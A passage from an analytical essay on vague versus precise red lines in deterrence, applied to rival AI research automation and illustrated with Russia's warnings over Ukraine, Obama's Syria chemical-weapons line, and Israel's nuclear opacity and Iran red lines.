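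Both columns matter for a red line, because the level the rival chooses determines how dangerous its AI becomes, and the chance of staying within the limit determines how likely an attack is. With a standard deviation of 100, the actor stops nearly a fifth short of where it would under an almost certain limit, but it still has an 18 percent chance of breaking the rule by accident. This risk does not appear in the worked example because the uncertain zone there has a sharp lower edge, where the rival can stop in complete safety.

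### Ambiguity about weapons

A rival can also be vague by hiding what it has built. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction. The small power can invest in developing them, though the attempt may fail, and it can refuse inspections, which the model assumes are cheap and never wrong. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might share the weapons with terrorists.

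If everyone always learns whether the small power is armed, and weapons are not too expensive, the small power always tries to arm, because an opportunist would attack it if it were known to be defenseless. If nobody ever learns, doubt gives the small power some protection even without weapons, so an ordinary leader sometimes chooses not to build them if they are expensive enough. Baliga and Sjöström prove that at some of these prices, every type of big power is better off not knowing. But ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack an armed country they would have left alone had they known it was armed.

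Saddam Hussein tried to deter his enemies by leaving them in doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq no longer had them by the late 1990s, but he thought that removing all doubt would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded in 2003, citing those weapons as a reason.

The paper gives little support to vague red lines, because the ambiguity it studies is about what the small power has, not what would provoke the big one. It is more relevant to the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to obtain by threatening sabotage. In the model, a tough message that brings in inspectors also makes the small power more likely to arm.

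That result may not carry over to AI, because the small power in the model is protected by finished weapons. A half-finished AI project would offer no protection, and hiding it might provoke an attack. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state partway through a weapons program may be vulnerable to a preemptive strike, but they leave this case for later work.

### Salami tactics and probing

The analysis so far has assumed that the rival makes a single choice. In practice, it could take a small step, see what happens, and then take another. AI research is suited to this approach because companies are likely to automate it gradually.

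In Schelling's example, a child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single movement seems worth a fight. States do something similar with territory. Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013) describes a state taking small slices until others realize that it has taken everything. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the strategy as repeated, limited faits accomplis that expand a state's influence without setting off a major war. Maass's model suggests that the strategy is most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, when each gain is easy to make and hard to reverse, and when the state can calm fears that it will take more.

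Salami tactics can defeat even a precise line. The worked example rules them out by assuming that a tiny violation brings the same expected loss as a huge one. But a real government might well decide not to bomb a datacenter if a rival went from automating 50 percent of its research to 51 percent.

A rival that probes takes the same small steps to find out where the line is, or whether the threat is real, and this makes vagueness less effective. Suppose the rival held at 0.4 by the vague line with w = 0.1 can now advance gradually and learns at once when it has crossed. Any response comes at that moment or not at all. If the rival crosses, it carries on to 1 and ends up with 40 on average, no worse than if it had stayed at 0.4. If it reaches 0.5 without crossing, it has 50. The two outcomes are equally likely, so advancing to 0.5 is worth 45 on average. Beyond 0.5, the risk of crossing outweighs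 the gain from advancing.

An ambiguous red line, which seemed to restrain the rival more, now fails half the time, and the rival then automates everything. If the line is declared at 0.5, the rival knows where it is and stops there.

Probing is also dangerous for both sides. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) model a defender that may be bluffing. When audience costs are too small to prevent bluffs, a challenger sometimes tests a defender it wrongly suspects is irresolute, and war follows. They propose that a state decide in advance, perhaps by law, which costly signals it will send at each level of resolve, while remaining free to fight or back down. In their model, this makes war less likely than limited audience costs do.

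### Russia's warnings over arms for Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine has tested these ideas with the roles reversed, since Moscow made the threats and Western governments had to work out how far they could go. As the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face "consequences such as they have never seen in their history", but he did not say exactly what would count as interference.

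According to Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, Washington responded to Russia's unclear red lines by probing and waiting. President Biden first said that American troops would not fight Russia unless it attacked the United States or an ally, and that Washington would not try to remove Putin or encourage strikes inside Russia. He also ruled out a NATO no-fly zone. Within those limits, the United States and its allies sent Ukraine a more capable weapon, watched for Russia's reaction and then sent the next one.

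Western governments first sent Ukraine portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, then rocket artillery, and later armored vehicles and more advanced air defenses. In January 2023, Britain, Germany and the United States agreed to send tanks. Russian leaders had threatened that an attack on Crimea would "ignite judgment day", but in May 2023 Britain supplied missiles that could reach it. That same month, Biden approved training Ukrainian pilots on F-16 fighter jets. Russia protested and hinted at nuclear war, but up to that point it had not attacked a NATO member or used a nuclear weapon.

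Western governments behaved much more like the probing rival than like one that had to make a single final choice. They neither kept well clear of every possible line nor ignored the threats. Stein concludes that Russia failed to stop the aid from growing but did limit its scope and slow its delivery. Villar Bolaños, in an article for the European Student Think Tank, adds that each line the West crossed safely made later Russian warnings less believable, though fear of escalation still kept Western troops out of the war.

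The red line that held, against fighting Russian forces directly, was also the clearest. Direct fighting is plainly different from arming Ukraine, whereas a longer-range missile differs only in degree from a shorter-range one. This fits the idea that threats work best at natural boundaries. But Western leaders had strong reasons of their own to avoid war with a nuclear power, and might have stayed out even if Putin had said nothing. It is also hard to know how much of the delay in sending weapons came from fear of Russia and how much from ordinary problems such as training crews and finding equipment.

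Even a delay can benefit the side making the threats. Solodkyy (2024), in *The Failure of 'Escalation Management'*, a paper from a Ukrainian think tank, argues that Western fears deepened and prolonged the war in Ukraine. Echevarria (2025), in *Weaponizing Risk*, thinks NATO's leaders managed the danger responsibly, but that in doing so they helped Russia deter them. He also thinks Western analysts have given Moscow too little credit for this.

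In late 2024, Russia went beyond warnings. In September, Putin threatened the West to try to influence an American review of the ban on firing longer-range Western missiles into Russia, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. In November, Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Within hours, Moscow announced a nuclear doctrine that explicitly covered attacks by non-nuclear states supported by a nuclear power. Two days later, Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an intermediate-range missile of a type better suited to carrying nuclear warheads. Baev (2024), in *Escalation Management*, judged that the strike had far more strategic resonance than physical effect. It gave Putin an option between threats and nuclear war, but it punished Ukraine and not the countries that had supplied the missiles.

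The remaining threats were not necessarily empty. The National Interest's *The Perils Of Escalation With Russia Are Still Very Real* argues that an unpunished crossing does not prove that the threat was a bluff, since repeated provocations may build pressure until Moscow decides to restore its credibility. Stein similarly worries that leaders who probe in small steps may become overconfident after several safe ones, and that they cannot know which step will go too far.

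The most dangerous period Stein describes eased partly because Russia made its red line clearer. In the autumn of 2022, with Russian troops in retreat, American intelligence overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, then spoke at length with his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, about when Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use. In Stein's view, Gerasimov reduced the uncertainty by defining those conditions, and made the threat more believable if the conditions were ever met.

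## What happened when the United States declared a line on Syria's chemical weapons?

President Obama drew his line on Syria in public, in reply to a reporter, whereas Gerasimov explained Russia's conditions in a private conversation between senior officers. Obama's government spent much of the following year deciding whether Syria had crossed the line.

Syria's civil war grew out of the government's attempt to crush an uprising in 2011. President Bashar al-Assad had mustard agent, the nerve agents sarin and VX, and thousands of munitions that could carry them. By the summer of 2012, foreign governments worried that his army would use these weapons or that someone else would get hold of them.

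### Obama's words in August 2012

On August 20, 2012, Obama made an unscheduled visit to the White House press room. Judging by the White House transcript, reporters mostly wanted to discuss domestic politics. Chuck Todd, a television correspondent, asked whether Obama envisioned using the military in Syria, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe, and also asked about Mitt Romney's tax returns.

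Obama replied that a red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would "change my calculus". When a reporter asked again whether the weapons were safe, he said his government had warned every player in the region of "enormous consequences" if it saw chemical weapons moved or used.

Obama had now described the trigger in two ways. "A whole bunch" might not include a small attack, whereas his later wording covered any use. He had also not said what he would do, and a change in his calculus did not commit him to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) nevertheless reported a red line for US military intervention, and most people have understood it that way since. In the same answer, Obama repeated that Assad needed to step down, so Assad had little reason to think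 that Washington would leave him alone if he obeyed.

In December 2012, Obama dropped the mention of quantity from his earlier warning and told Assad that using chemical weapons would have consequences. But in March 2013, he said only that proof of their use would be a "game changer". Guzansky reads this as an attempt to reduce the American commitment while still deterring Assad.

### Small attacks and slow proof

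In April 2013, American intelligence agencies assessed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syrian forces had used sarin on a small scale. Obama wanted firmer evidence. In June, Rhodes explained in *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* that the president had told the agencies to look for "credible and corroborated information", and that Syria had refused to let the United Nations investigate.

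On June 13, the administration announced that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons. American intelligence estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. In response, the administration said it would send weapons to the rebels but would not get directly involved.

One obvious reason for the caution was that the United States had invaded Iraq ten years earlier over weapons that did not exist. A few weeks before the worst attack, Guzansky argued that the administration was also deliberately playing down what had happened because it did not want to act. Whatever the reason, Assad's forces had used a nerve agent several times, and the United States had responded with a long investigation and an offer of arms to his enemies.

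Syria may have used small amounts of chemical weapons for military reasons rather than to test the American line, though the attacks resemble the probing described in the previous section. American intelligence later judged that Assad used chemical weapons mainly to break stalemates where his troops were struggling to take ground. Small amounts might have been enough for that purpose.

### Ghouta and the strike that never came

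Early on August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons*, released nine days later, gave a preliminary death toll of 1,429, including at least 426 children. British intelligence counted at least 350 dead. The toll remains disputed, but even going by the British figure, most people would say the attack involved "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, the threshold President Obama had set in 2012.

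American officials could prove this attack much faster than the small ones. Satellites detected rockets leaving government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports appeared on social media. In under three hours, three hospitals received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve-agent exposure. The United States also intercepted a senior Syrian official confirming that the regime had used chemical weapons.

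In the three days before the attack, the United States had collected intelligence on Syrian specialists preparing chemical munitions. Obama's line covered moving the weapons as well as using them, so Syria had arguably crossed it before the attack began. It is unclear whether analysts understood this intelligence in time to warn anyone.

Obama prepared to strike Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron recalled the British Parliament to seek support for a strike. On August 29, the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a motion that accepted military action in principle. Two days later, Obama said he had decided to attack but would ask Congress for approval.

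According to *Fighting for Credibility*, an article on US reputation from the Gulf War to Syria, Obama and his senior advisers argued at every press conference and congressional hearing that American credibility was at stake. But polls showed that most Americans opposed a strike, and although a Senate committee narrowly approved a resolution, neither chamber held a full vote. This case fits audience-cost theory poorly, because voters who never wanted the president to carry out a threat are unlikely to punish him for dropping it.

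Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, defends Obama for going to Congress on constitutional grounds, arguing that his critics were in effect asking a president to go to war on his own authority. That may be right, but Obama could have sought Congress's approval a year earlier, when he made the threat.

### The agreement to remove the weapons

At an event in London on September 9, Secretary of State John Kerry described the planned strike as an "unbelievably small, limited kind of effort". A reporter there asked him whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad was not about to do it. Within hours, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea. Syria accepted, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote.

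Kerry and Lavrov agreed in Geneva on September 14 that Syria would list its weapons within a week and that the weapons would be eliminated by mid-2014. That same day, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. By the following June, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country. The treaty's watchdog, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has since verified the destruction of all the chemicals removed and of 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

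### Chlorine, sarin and American missiles

The agreement let Syria keep chlorine, which has ordinary uses such as treating water. The treaty permits countries to own chlorine but forbids using it as a weapon. Government helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel areas by April 2014, and international investigators later held the government responsible for several of these attacks.

| Period | Attacks by Syrian forces | American response |
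|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | Small sarin attacks | Arms for the rebels |
| August 2013 | Sarin at Ghouta | Threat of a strike, then the agreement with Russia |
| 2014–2016 | Repeated use of chlorine | Condemnation and sanctions |
| April 2017 | Sarin at Khan Shaykhun, more than 80 dead | 59 cruise missiles fired at one air base |
| April 2018 | Chlorine at Douma, dozens dead | Strikes on three sites, with Britain and France |

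Assad could not easily have worked out a rule from these responses. Quillen (2026), reviewing the book *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, writes that the weak reaction to chlorine left Assad wondering where the red line was. For years, only using sarin seemed to carry a serious risk of retaliation, yet the heaviest strike came in response to chlorine. The number of deaths at Douma may have mattered more than the chemical, but no American president had said that the death toll would determine the response.

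President Trump's two strikes also show what enforcing the line could achieve. The 2017 missile strike showed that he would use force, but the Douma chemical attack still followed a year later. This supports Defense Priorities' view that a strike in 2013 might not have changed Assad's behavior, though it is weaker evidence about the effect of a larger attack than the one Trump ordered. Syrian forces had stopped using chemical weapons by about 2020, but by then Assad appeared to have won the war and had less use for them.

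### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look for what he had hidden. The inspectors had known for years that his declaration was incomplete. By May 2026, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised about the declaration since 2014. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in the chemical weapons program.

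That month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the old regime had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors.

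In June, Syria declared another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, according to a UN official's briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had seen Syrian chemical munitions destroyed. Syria's ambassador told the same meeting that Israeli attacks had at times halted the search, which is still going on. In early November, a team identified what may be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

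The 2013 agreement was still an achievement, though these discoveries make it a smaller one. It removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a government in the middle of a civil war, and no bombing campaign would have been certain to destroy as much. But Assad kept enough to carry out the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and inspectors working with his government's permission could not find it all.

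### Why the demand worked better than the warning

*The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf and his British colleagues Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran, describes repeated failures of deterrence and a partial success for compellence. Compellence is supposed to be harder than deterrence, but "in Syria, exactly the opposite happened", Knopf told Middlebury, the American college where he teaches. The three then wrote the book that Quillen reviewed.

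Moran, Bowen and Knopf object to what they call the "resolve plus bombs" formula, in which a government tries to look determined and backs up its threats with occasional air strikes. They think policymakers give too much attention to their own credibility and too little to what the other side wants. Assad wanted above all to stay in power, and a few damaged airfields mattered little by comparison, so even a threat he fully believed might not have stopped him. They suggest that a threat to his hold on power would have had a better chance, but accept that making one was difficult for Obama, who did not want another war and feared that Islamic extremists would take over if Assad fell.

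Assad also had no assurance that complying would keep him safe, since Obama had already called for him to step down. Libya's example gave him more reason to worry, because its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had given up his programs for weapons of mass destruction in 2003, and NATO helped rebels overthrow him eight years later. In September 2013, Russia gave Assad the assurance that Washington could not, and with its backing he could hand over his chemical weapons without expecting to lose power.

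The demand that Assad hand over his chemical weapons was easier to enforce than the earlier warning. It covered chemicals that inspectors could weigh and facilities they could visit, and it set deadlines. A partial handover would also have been a smaller sacrifice for Assad than it seemed, since he could keep his chlorine and hide some of his other chemicals.

*Red Line Revisited* (Singh, 2016) reports that Obama later said he was "very proud" of his decision not to strike, and that his officials argued the threat of force had opened the way to diplomacy. The timing supports that argument, because Syria offered to give up its chemical weapons only when an attack seemed close. Phil Gordon, Obama's former Middle East adviser, still thought the United States should have attacked. An article from the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, called the outcome "a brilliant victory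 for Assad". While Assad was handing over his chemical weapons, the United States needed his cooperation and had good reason not to try to remove him.

Vagueness about the American response may have helped. Kerry was promising a tiny operation, but according to Quillen, the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya made Assad and Putin worry that Washington might want regime change. Obama had drawn the opposite lesson from those wars. If Assad gave way because he feared a much larger attack than the one Obama was planning, stating the punishment precisely would have weakened the threat.

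Quillen admires the book but doubts that its theory could predict much, because the authors can explain each outcome by whichever of credibility, motivation and assurance fits. They also sometimes seem to infer from Assad's use of sarin that he felt threatened. Late 2024 is a difficult test for the theory, because Assad used no chemical weapons even though rebels were closing in on Damascus and his survival was more at risk than ever. The authors think his army was too weak and collapsed too fast. The American delegate told the Security Council in September 2026 that the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction were empty, which fits this explanation, though other munitions may have been ready for use.

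### Did backing down damage American credibility elsewhere?

In July 2013, Guzansky warned that wavering over Syria could lead allies and enemies to doubt other American threats, especially those against Iran. Russian troops seized Crimea about six months after Obama called off the strike, and many of his critics connected the two events.

The sequence of events is weak evidence that Obama's decision not to strike Syria encouraged Russia to seize Crimea. Russia acted after protesters drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president from power in February 2014. Russia had a major naval base in Crimea, and the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, as Obama pointed out, when the American president was George W. Bush, who was clearly willing to use force and had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq.

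Research on reputation is divided. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. He concluded that they considered the opponent's military power and the interests it had at stake, and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American officials kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet power grew. On this view, Putin would have considered how much the United States cared about Crimea and what it could do there, and Syria would hardly have mattered.

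Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged that view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They found that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Their statistics cover many countries over a long period, so they can show a general tendency but not whether it operated in Crimea. Weakness may also make countries both back down more often and attract more challenges, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tried to allow for such differences.

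The Syrian case contains evidence for both sides. If Assad and Putin feared regime change because of Iraq and Libya, they judged the United States by its conduct elsewhere, and other governments could have judged it by its conduct in Syria. Yet Assad, who had watched more closely than anyone as Obama backed away, does not seem to have decided that Obama was harmless. In the account Quillen reviews, Assad returned to using chemical weapons partly because he thought the danger of an American attack had fallen after Obama left office. His use of chlorine under Obama suggests he thought the danger came mainly from using sarin.

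Trump may have encouraged Assad by concentrating on the Islamic State. On March 30, 2017, five days before the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Trump's ambassador to the United Nations said that removing Assad was no longer a priority. Her remark cannot be the whole explanation, because OPCW investigators have linked Assad's air force to a sarin attack on March 24, six days before she spoke.

The American decision not to strike Syria probably had little influence on Russia's decision to take Crimea, though nobody outside the Kremlin can rule it out. The case for lasting harm to American credibility is stronger within Syria, where Assad faced the same threat again. Obama's advisers may have added to any damage by spending two weeks telling the world that failing to strike would destroy that credibility.

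### What was wrong with the line

Obama improvised his answer, which explains the clumsy wording but not why the problems lasted. His government had a year to settle on a trigger, decide how much proof it needed and find out who would support a strike. A prepared speech that left those questions open would have caused the same problems.

Leaving the quantity undefined did more harm. Schelling had used a complete ban on poison gas as an example of a line that needs little explanation, but Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" left it unclear how much use would cross the line. Assad's forces then spent months carrying out small chemical attacks that stayed below that threshold or perhaps just exceeded it.

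A ban on any use of chemical weapons would have obliged Obama to act in the spring of 2013, over far fewer deaths and with weaker evidence. He was even less likely to find support for a war then than in August. The stricter line would have been clearer, but it might have exposed his reluctance to act several months earlier.

A lower threshold would also have been harder to police, because a government has to prove smaller violations. The administration took about two months to confirm its April assessment of the small attacks, but only nine days to publish its case on Ghouta. Sarin leaves traces in blood and soil, but a government trying to show that a rival had automated too much of its AI research might have no such physical evidence.

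The Ghouta attack shows that the lack of an agreed response was a separate problem from the line's wording and the evidence. The attack was plainly large enough to cross the line, and the United States was confident within days about who was responsible. Obama still could not persuade Parliament, Congress or the public to support what he had threatened. If he had sought agreement on a response from Britain and Congress in 2012, he could have acted quickly with their support, or learned of their refusal before he drew the line.

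Israel was enforcing its own red line in Syria that same year. Its leaders had warned Assad not to send advanced missiles and chemical weapons to Hezbollah, and Guzansky describes attacks on weapons shipments in January, May and July 2013 that observers attributed to Israel. The Israeli government did not claim responsibility, which let Assad play down the attacks, and both Syria and Hezbollah put off any serious retaliation. But the attacks destroyed some of the weapons without persuading anyone to stop sending them, so Israel had to attack more than once. Guzansky counts the attacks as evidence that Israel's deterrence had failed or worn out.

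## What do Israel's silence about its own bomb and its open line on Iran's show?

Israel refused to claim its 2013 attacks in Syria, much as it has long refused to confirm or deny having nuclear weapons, which almost everyone believes it has had for more than fifty years. Israeli leaders have been far more outspoken about Iran's nuclear program. At the United Nations in 2012, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb.

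### A promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons

Israel started its nuclear project at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s. Its standard promise was that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. The historian Avner Cohen, in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, dates this promise to the mid-1960s, before Israel had a weapon. Israel made it first privately and then publicly.

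The promise depends on what "introduce" means. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, told Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, that he thought a country introduced a weapon only by testing it and publicly declaring it (Cohen and Burr 2006). On that reading, Israel could own a bomb without breaking its promise.

Some American officials wanted a stricter promise. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified documents, describes a secret debate during Richard Nixon's first year as president. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to restrain the Israeli program. Washington could have used the Phantom jets Israel was waiting for as leverage, but Nixon declined to. In July 1969, two officials asked Rabin what the promise meant, whether Israel would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and what it planned to do about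 missiles. The State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon, shows that the two officials wanted Israel to confirm that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them.

Prime Minister Golda Meir met Nixon that September. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon, declare it or make it visible. Nixon then stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970, Rabin told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that Israel would not sign the treaty. The White House later ended the annual American visits to Dimona.

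Few American officials knew about this understanding. In mid-1970 a State Department official was still trying to arrange the next visit to Dimona. When the American ambassador to Israel and an assistant secretary of state asked for a record of the Nixon–Meir meeting, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen one. The understanding probably survived this secrecy because it mostly required officials to do nothing. A private red line that required action at a particular moment would be harder to keep secret from the people who had to enforce it.

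### What silence buys

Cohen (2008) argues in *Israel* that opacity lets Israel benefit from nuclear deterrence without threatening anyone or even admitting that it has the weapons. The United States protected Israel from criticism at the United Nations and elsewhere, and other Western governments showed little interest in the subject. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, revealed details of the program to a British newspaper. Norway, which had supplied heavy water for the Dimona reactor, had the only Western government that made a political issue of it.

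An open declaration might have brought sanctions or encouraged an arms race, and Baliga and Sjöström mention avoiding these as a motive for silence when they introduce their model of ambiguity about weapons. Silence also helped Israel's enemies. Van Creveld (1991) explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Regional Conflict in the Middle East*, a study for the Pentagon, that an Egyptian government that admitted fearing the Israeli bomb would have faced pressure at home to build its own. Resisting that pressure would have meant conceding that Israel was there to stay.

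Israel's silence about its bomb did not stop other countries from trying to get one. Cohen counts four hostile nuclear programs, in Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and thinks the silence at most moderated them.

It could also have provoked an attack before the weapon was ready. In 1966 Anwar Sadat, then head of Egypt's parliament, told the American secretary of state that Egypt would have to launch a preventive war if Israel acquired a bomb. Egypt never did, but van Creveld warns that doubts about a neighbor's nuclear program can tempt a country to strike first. Israel struck first in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor.

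### Four private triggers

Cohen reports that Israeli defense thinkers in the 1960s tried to decide when Israel would use a nuclear weapon and identified four situations: a successful Arab advance into populated areas within Israel's post-1949 borders, the destruction of the Israeli air force, devastating air raids or chemical or biological attacks on Israeli cities, and a nuclear attack on Israeli territory. They thought each would threaten Israel's existence and leave it no other way to respond, but considered all four extremely improbable.

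On this account, Israel's private thinking was specific while its government said nothing in public. But secrecy makes the history hard to check, and Cohen describes his account as tentative. He attributes the list to defense intellectuals, which leaves open whether any Israeli cabinet adopted it.

Even with a private list, Israel's planners had not settled when to act. Using a nuclear weapon once an Arab army was among Israel's towns would endanger Israeli soldiers and civilians, but if Israel struck while the army was still approaching the border, the world would think it had acted too soon. The planners also wondered how Israel could deter anyone with a weapon it could not acknowledge. They concluded that Israel could not use the bomb without an explicit warning, so it would have to demonstrate the weapon first.

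### The war of 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal into the Sinai Peninsula, and Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both areas in 1967. Israel's nuclear weapons did not deter the attack, even though Egyptian leaders knew about them. President Gamal Abdel Nasser had reportedly told Libya's leader in 1969 that Israel probably had a nuclear bomb, and the New York Times had reported in 1970 that the US government was making policy on that assumption.

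Israel's nuclear weapons may have limited the 1973 attack. Sadat, Egypt's president, ordered his army to take a strip only six to ten miles deep. General Mohammed el-Gamasy and the government spokesman Tahseen Basheer both said they had thought a nuclear response unlikely as long as Egypt did not threaten Israel's pre-1967 borders. Early in the war, Sadat sent word through Kissinger that Egypt did not intend to widen the fighting. According to Murhaf Jouejati, who had spoken with Syrian officials, Syria's army stopped where it did on October 7 partly to show Israel that it would go no further.

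Egypt and Syria therefore stayed well away from the first of the four triggers, although Israel had never told them about it. They could infer it, because a nuclear-armed Israel would obviously resist an invasion that threatened its survival, and the old border was a natural boundary of the kind Schelling described.

But Egypt had other good reasons to stop. Israel had better tanks and aircraft, and Egyptian troops who advanced too far would lose the protection of their own air defenses. When Egyptian forces did push deeper into Sinai to relieve pressure on Syria, Israel drove them back with heavy losses. Sadat also had a limited aim, which was to draw the United States into negotiations over Sinai, and he had said that gaining ten centimeters of land east of the canal would be enough. One Egyptian officer remembered gambling that Israel would not use nuclear weapons unless Egypt crossed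 Israel's borders, but added that crossing them was "not in our plan, or even in our capacity".

van Creveld finds plenty of circumstantial evidence that Egyptian leaders always took the Israeli bomb into account. He thinks documentary proof is impossible to find, because no Egyptian government could afford to admit it. That may be true, but it also makes his claim hard to disprove. The bomb probably gave Egypt one more reason to fight the limited war that it had already planned.

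Israeli leaders may have come closer to revealing their nuclear weapons in 1973 than the Arab advance required. *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013) describes an interview with Arnan Azaryahu, a former government adviser. By his account, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan returned from the front on October 7 fearing that Israel might be destroyed. After a formal cabinet discussion had ended and minutes were no longer being taken, Dayan proposed preparing nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

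Azaryahu was 91 when he gave this account, 35 years after the war. He learned of the exchange from a minister as the meeting broke up, and the official minutes of the earlier discussion contradict some of his details. Cohen still trusts the central story. If it is true, Dayan wanted to prepare a nuclear signal while the fighting was still outside Israel's 1949 borders and its air force was still operating. A private list of triggers did not determine what a frightened minister would propose, and an enemy who had obtained the list could have wrongly felt safe.

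In a more dramatic account, the American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Israel armed its nuclear weapons to blackmail Washington into sending military supplies. The head of Israel's nuclear agency at the time firmly denied this. William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East at the White House in 1973, confirmed that the United States had detected some kind of alert involving Israeli missiles. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) claims that Israel staged a nuclear alert in mid-October because it overestimated a Soviet threat. Israel gained nothing from the alert, and Moscow could not work out what it meant, since an unexplained signal from a government that never discusses its weapons is easy to misread.

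### Iraq's missiles in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about forty Scud missiles at Israel. All carried conventional warheads, although Iraq also had chemical and biological ones. That January, Saddam Hussein had told his advisers that Iraq would use "the other warheads" only in return for the warheads its enemies used.

Saddam took Israel's undeclared weapons seriously. In July 1990, he said Iraq's chemical and biological weapons were enough to deter Israel from using its nuclear ones. He also thought the Americans, the British and the Israelis might all use atomic weapons against him if the war went badly for his enemies. He apparently saw little difference between a declared arsenal and an undeclared one. This fits van Creveld's view that an undeclared bomb deters almost as well as a declared one once everybody knows it exists.

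Cohen considers the war a successful use of Israel's nuclear deterrent. But Iraq also had to consider the vague threats the United States had made over chemical weapons. In November 1990, before the clearest of those threats, Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz warned his colleagues that using chemical weapons would give the Americans an excuse for a nuclear attack. Israel's arsenal may have added to Iraq's caution, but nobody can say by how much.

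Israel's silence about its bomb did not keep missiles from hitting Israeli cities. Cohen concludes from the wars of 1967, 1973 and 1991 that Israel would almost certainly not use nuclear weapons unless an enemy used them first. An enemy that reached the same conclusion could do Israel a great deal of harm without expecting a nuclear response.

### Netanyahu's line on enriched uranium

Israel has been much more open about the weapons it will not let others build. After bombing the Iraqi reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government committed to preventive action against any hostile neighbor that came close to a bomb, a policy later called the Begin doctrine. The doctrine did not define "close," and Guzansky describes how Israeli leaders kept changing the definition as Iran's nuclear program advanced.

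| Israeli red line | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| Mastering uranium enrichment (2003) | Mastered it |
| Starting to enrich | Started |
| Using more than a limited number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Used more |
| Starting up the underground plant at Fordow | Started it up |
| Amassing enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb (2012) | Stayed below the line at first, then passed it years later |

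Iran crossed or got around the earlier lines without provoking an Israeli military attack. In Guzansky's view, Israel's warnings grew sterner while its credibility declined. But a red line that fails to deter a rival can still win support against it. Israeli leaders were also speaking to foreign governments, and he thinks they largely persuaded those governments to treat Iran's program as urgent.

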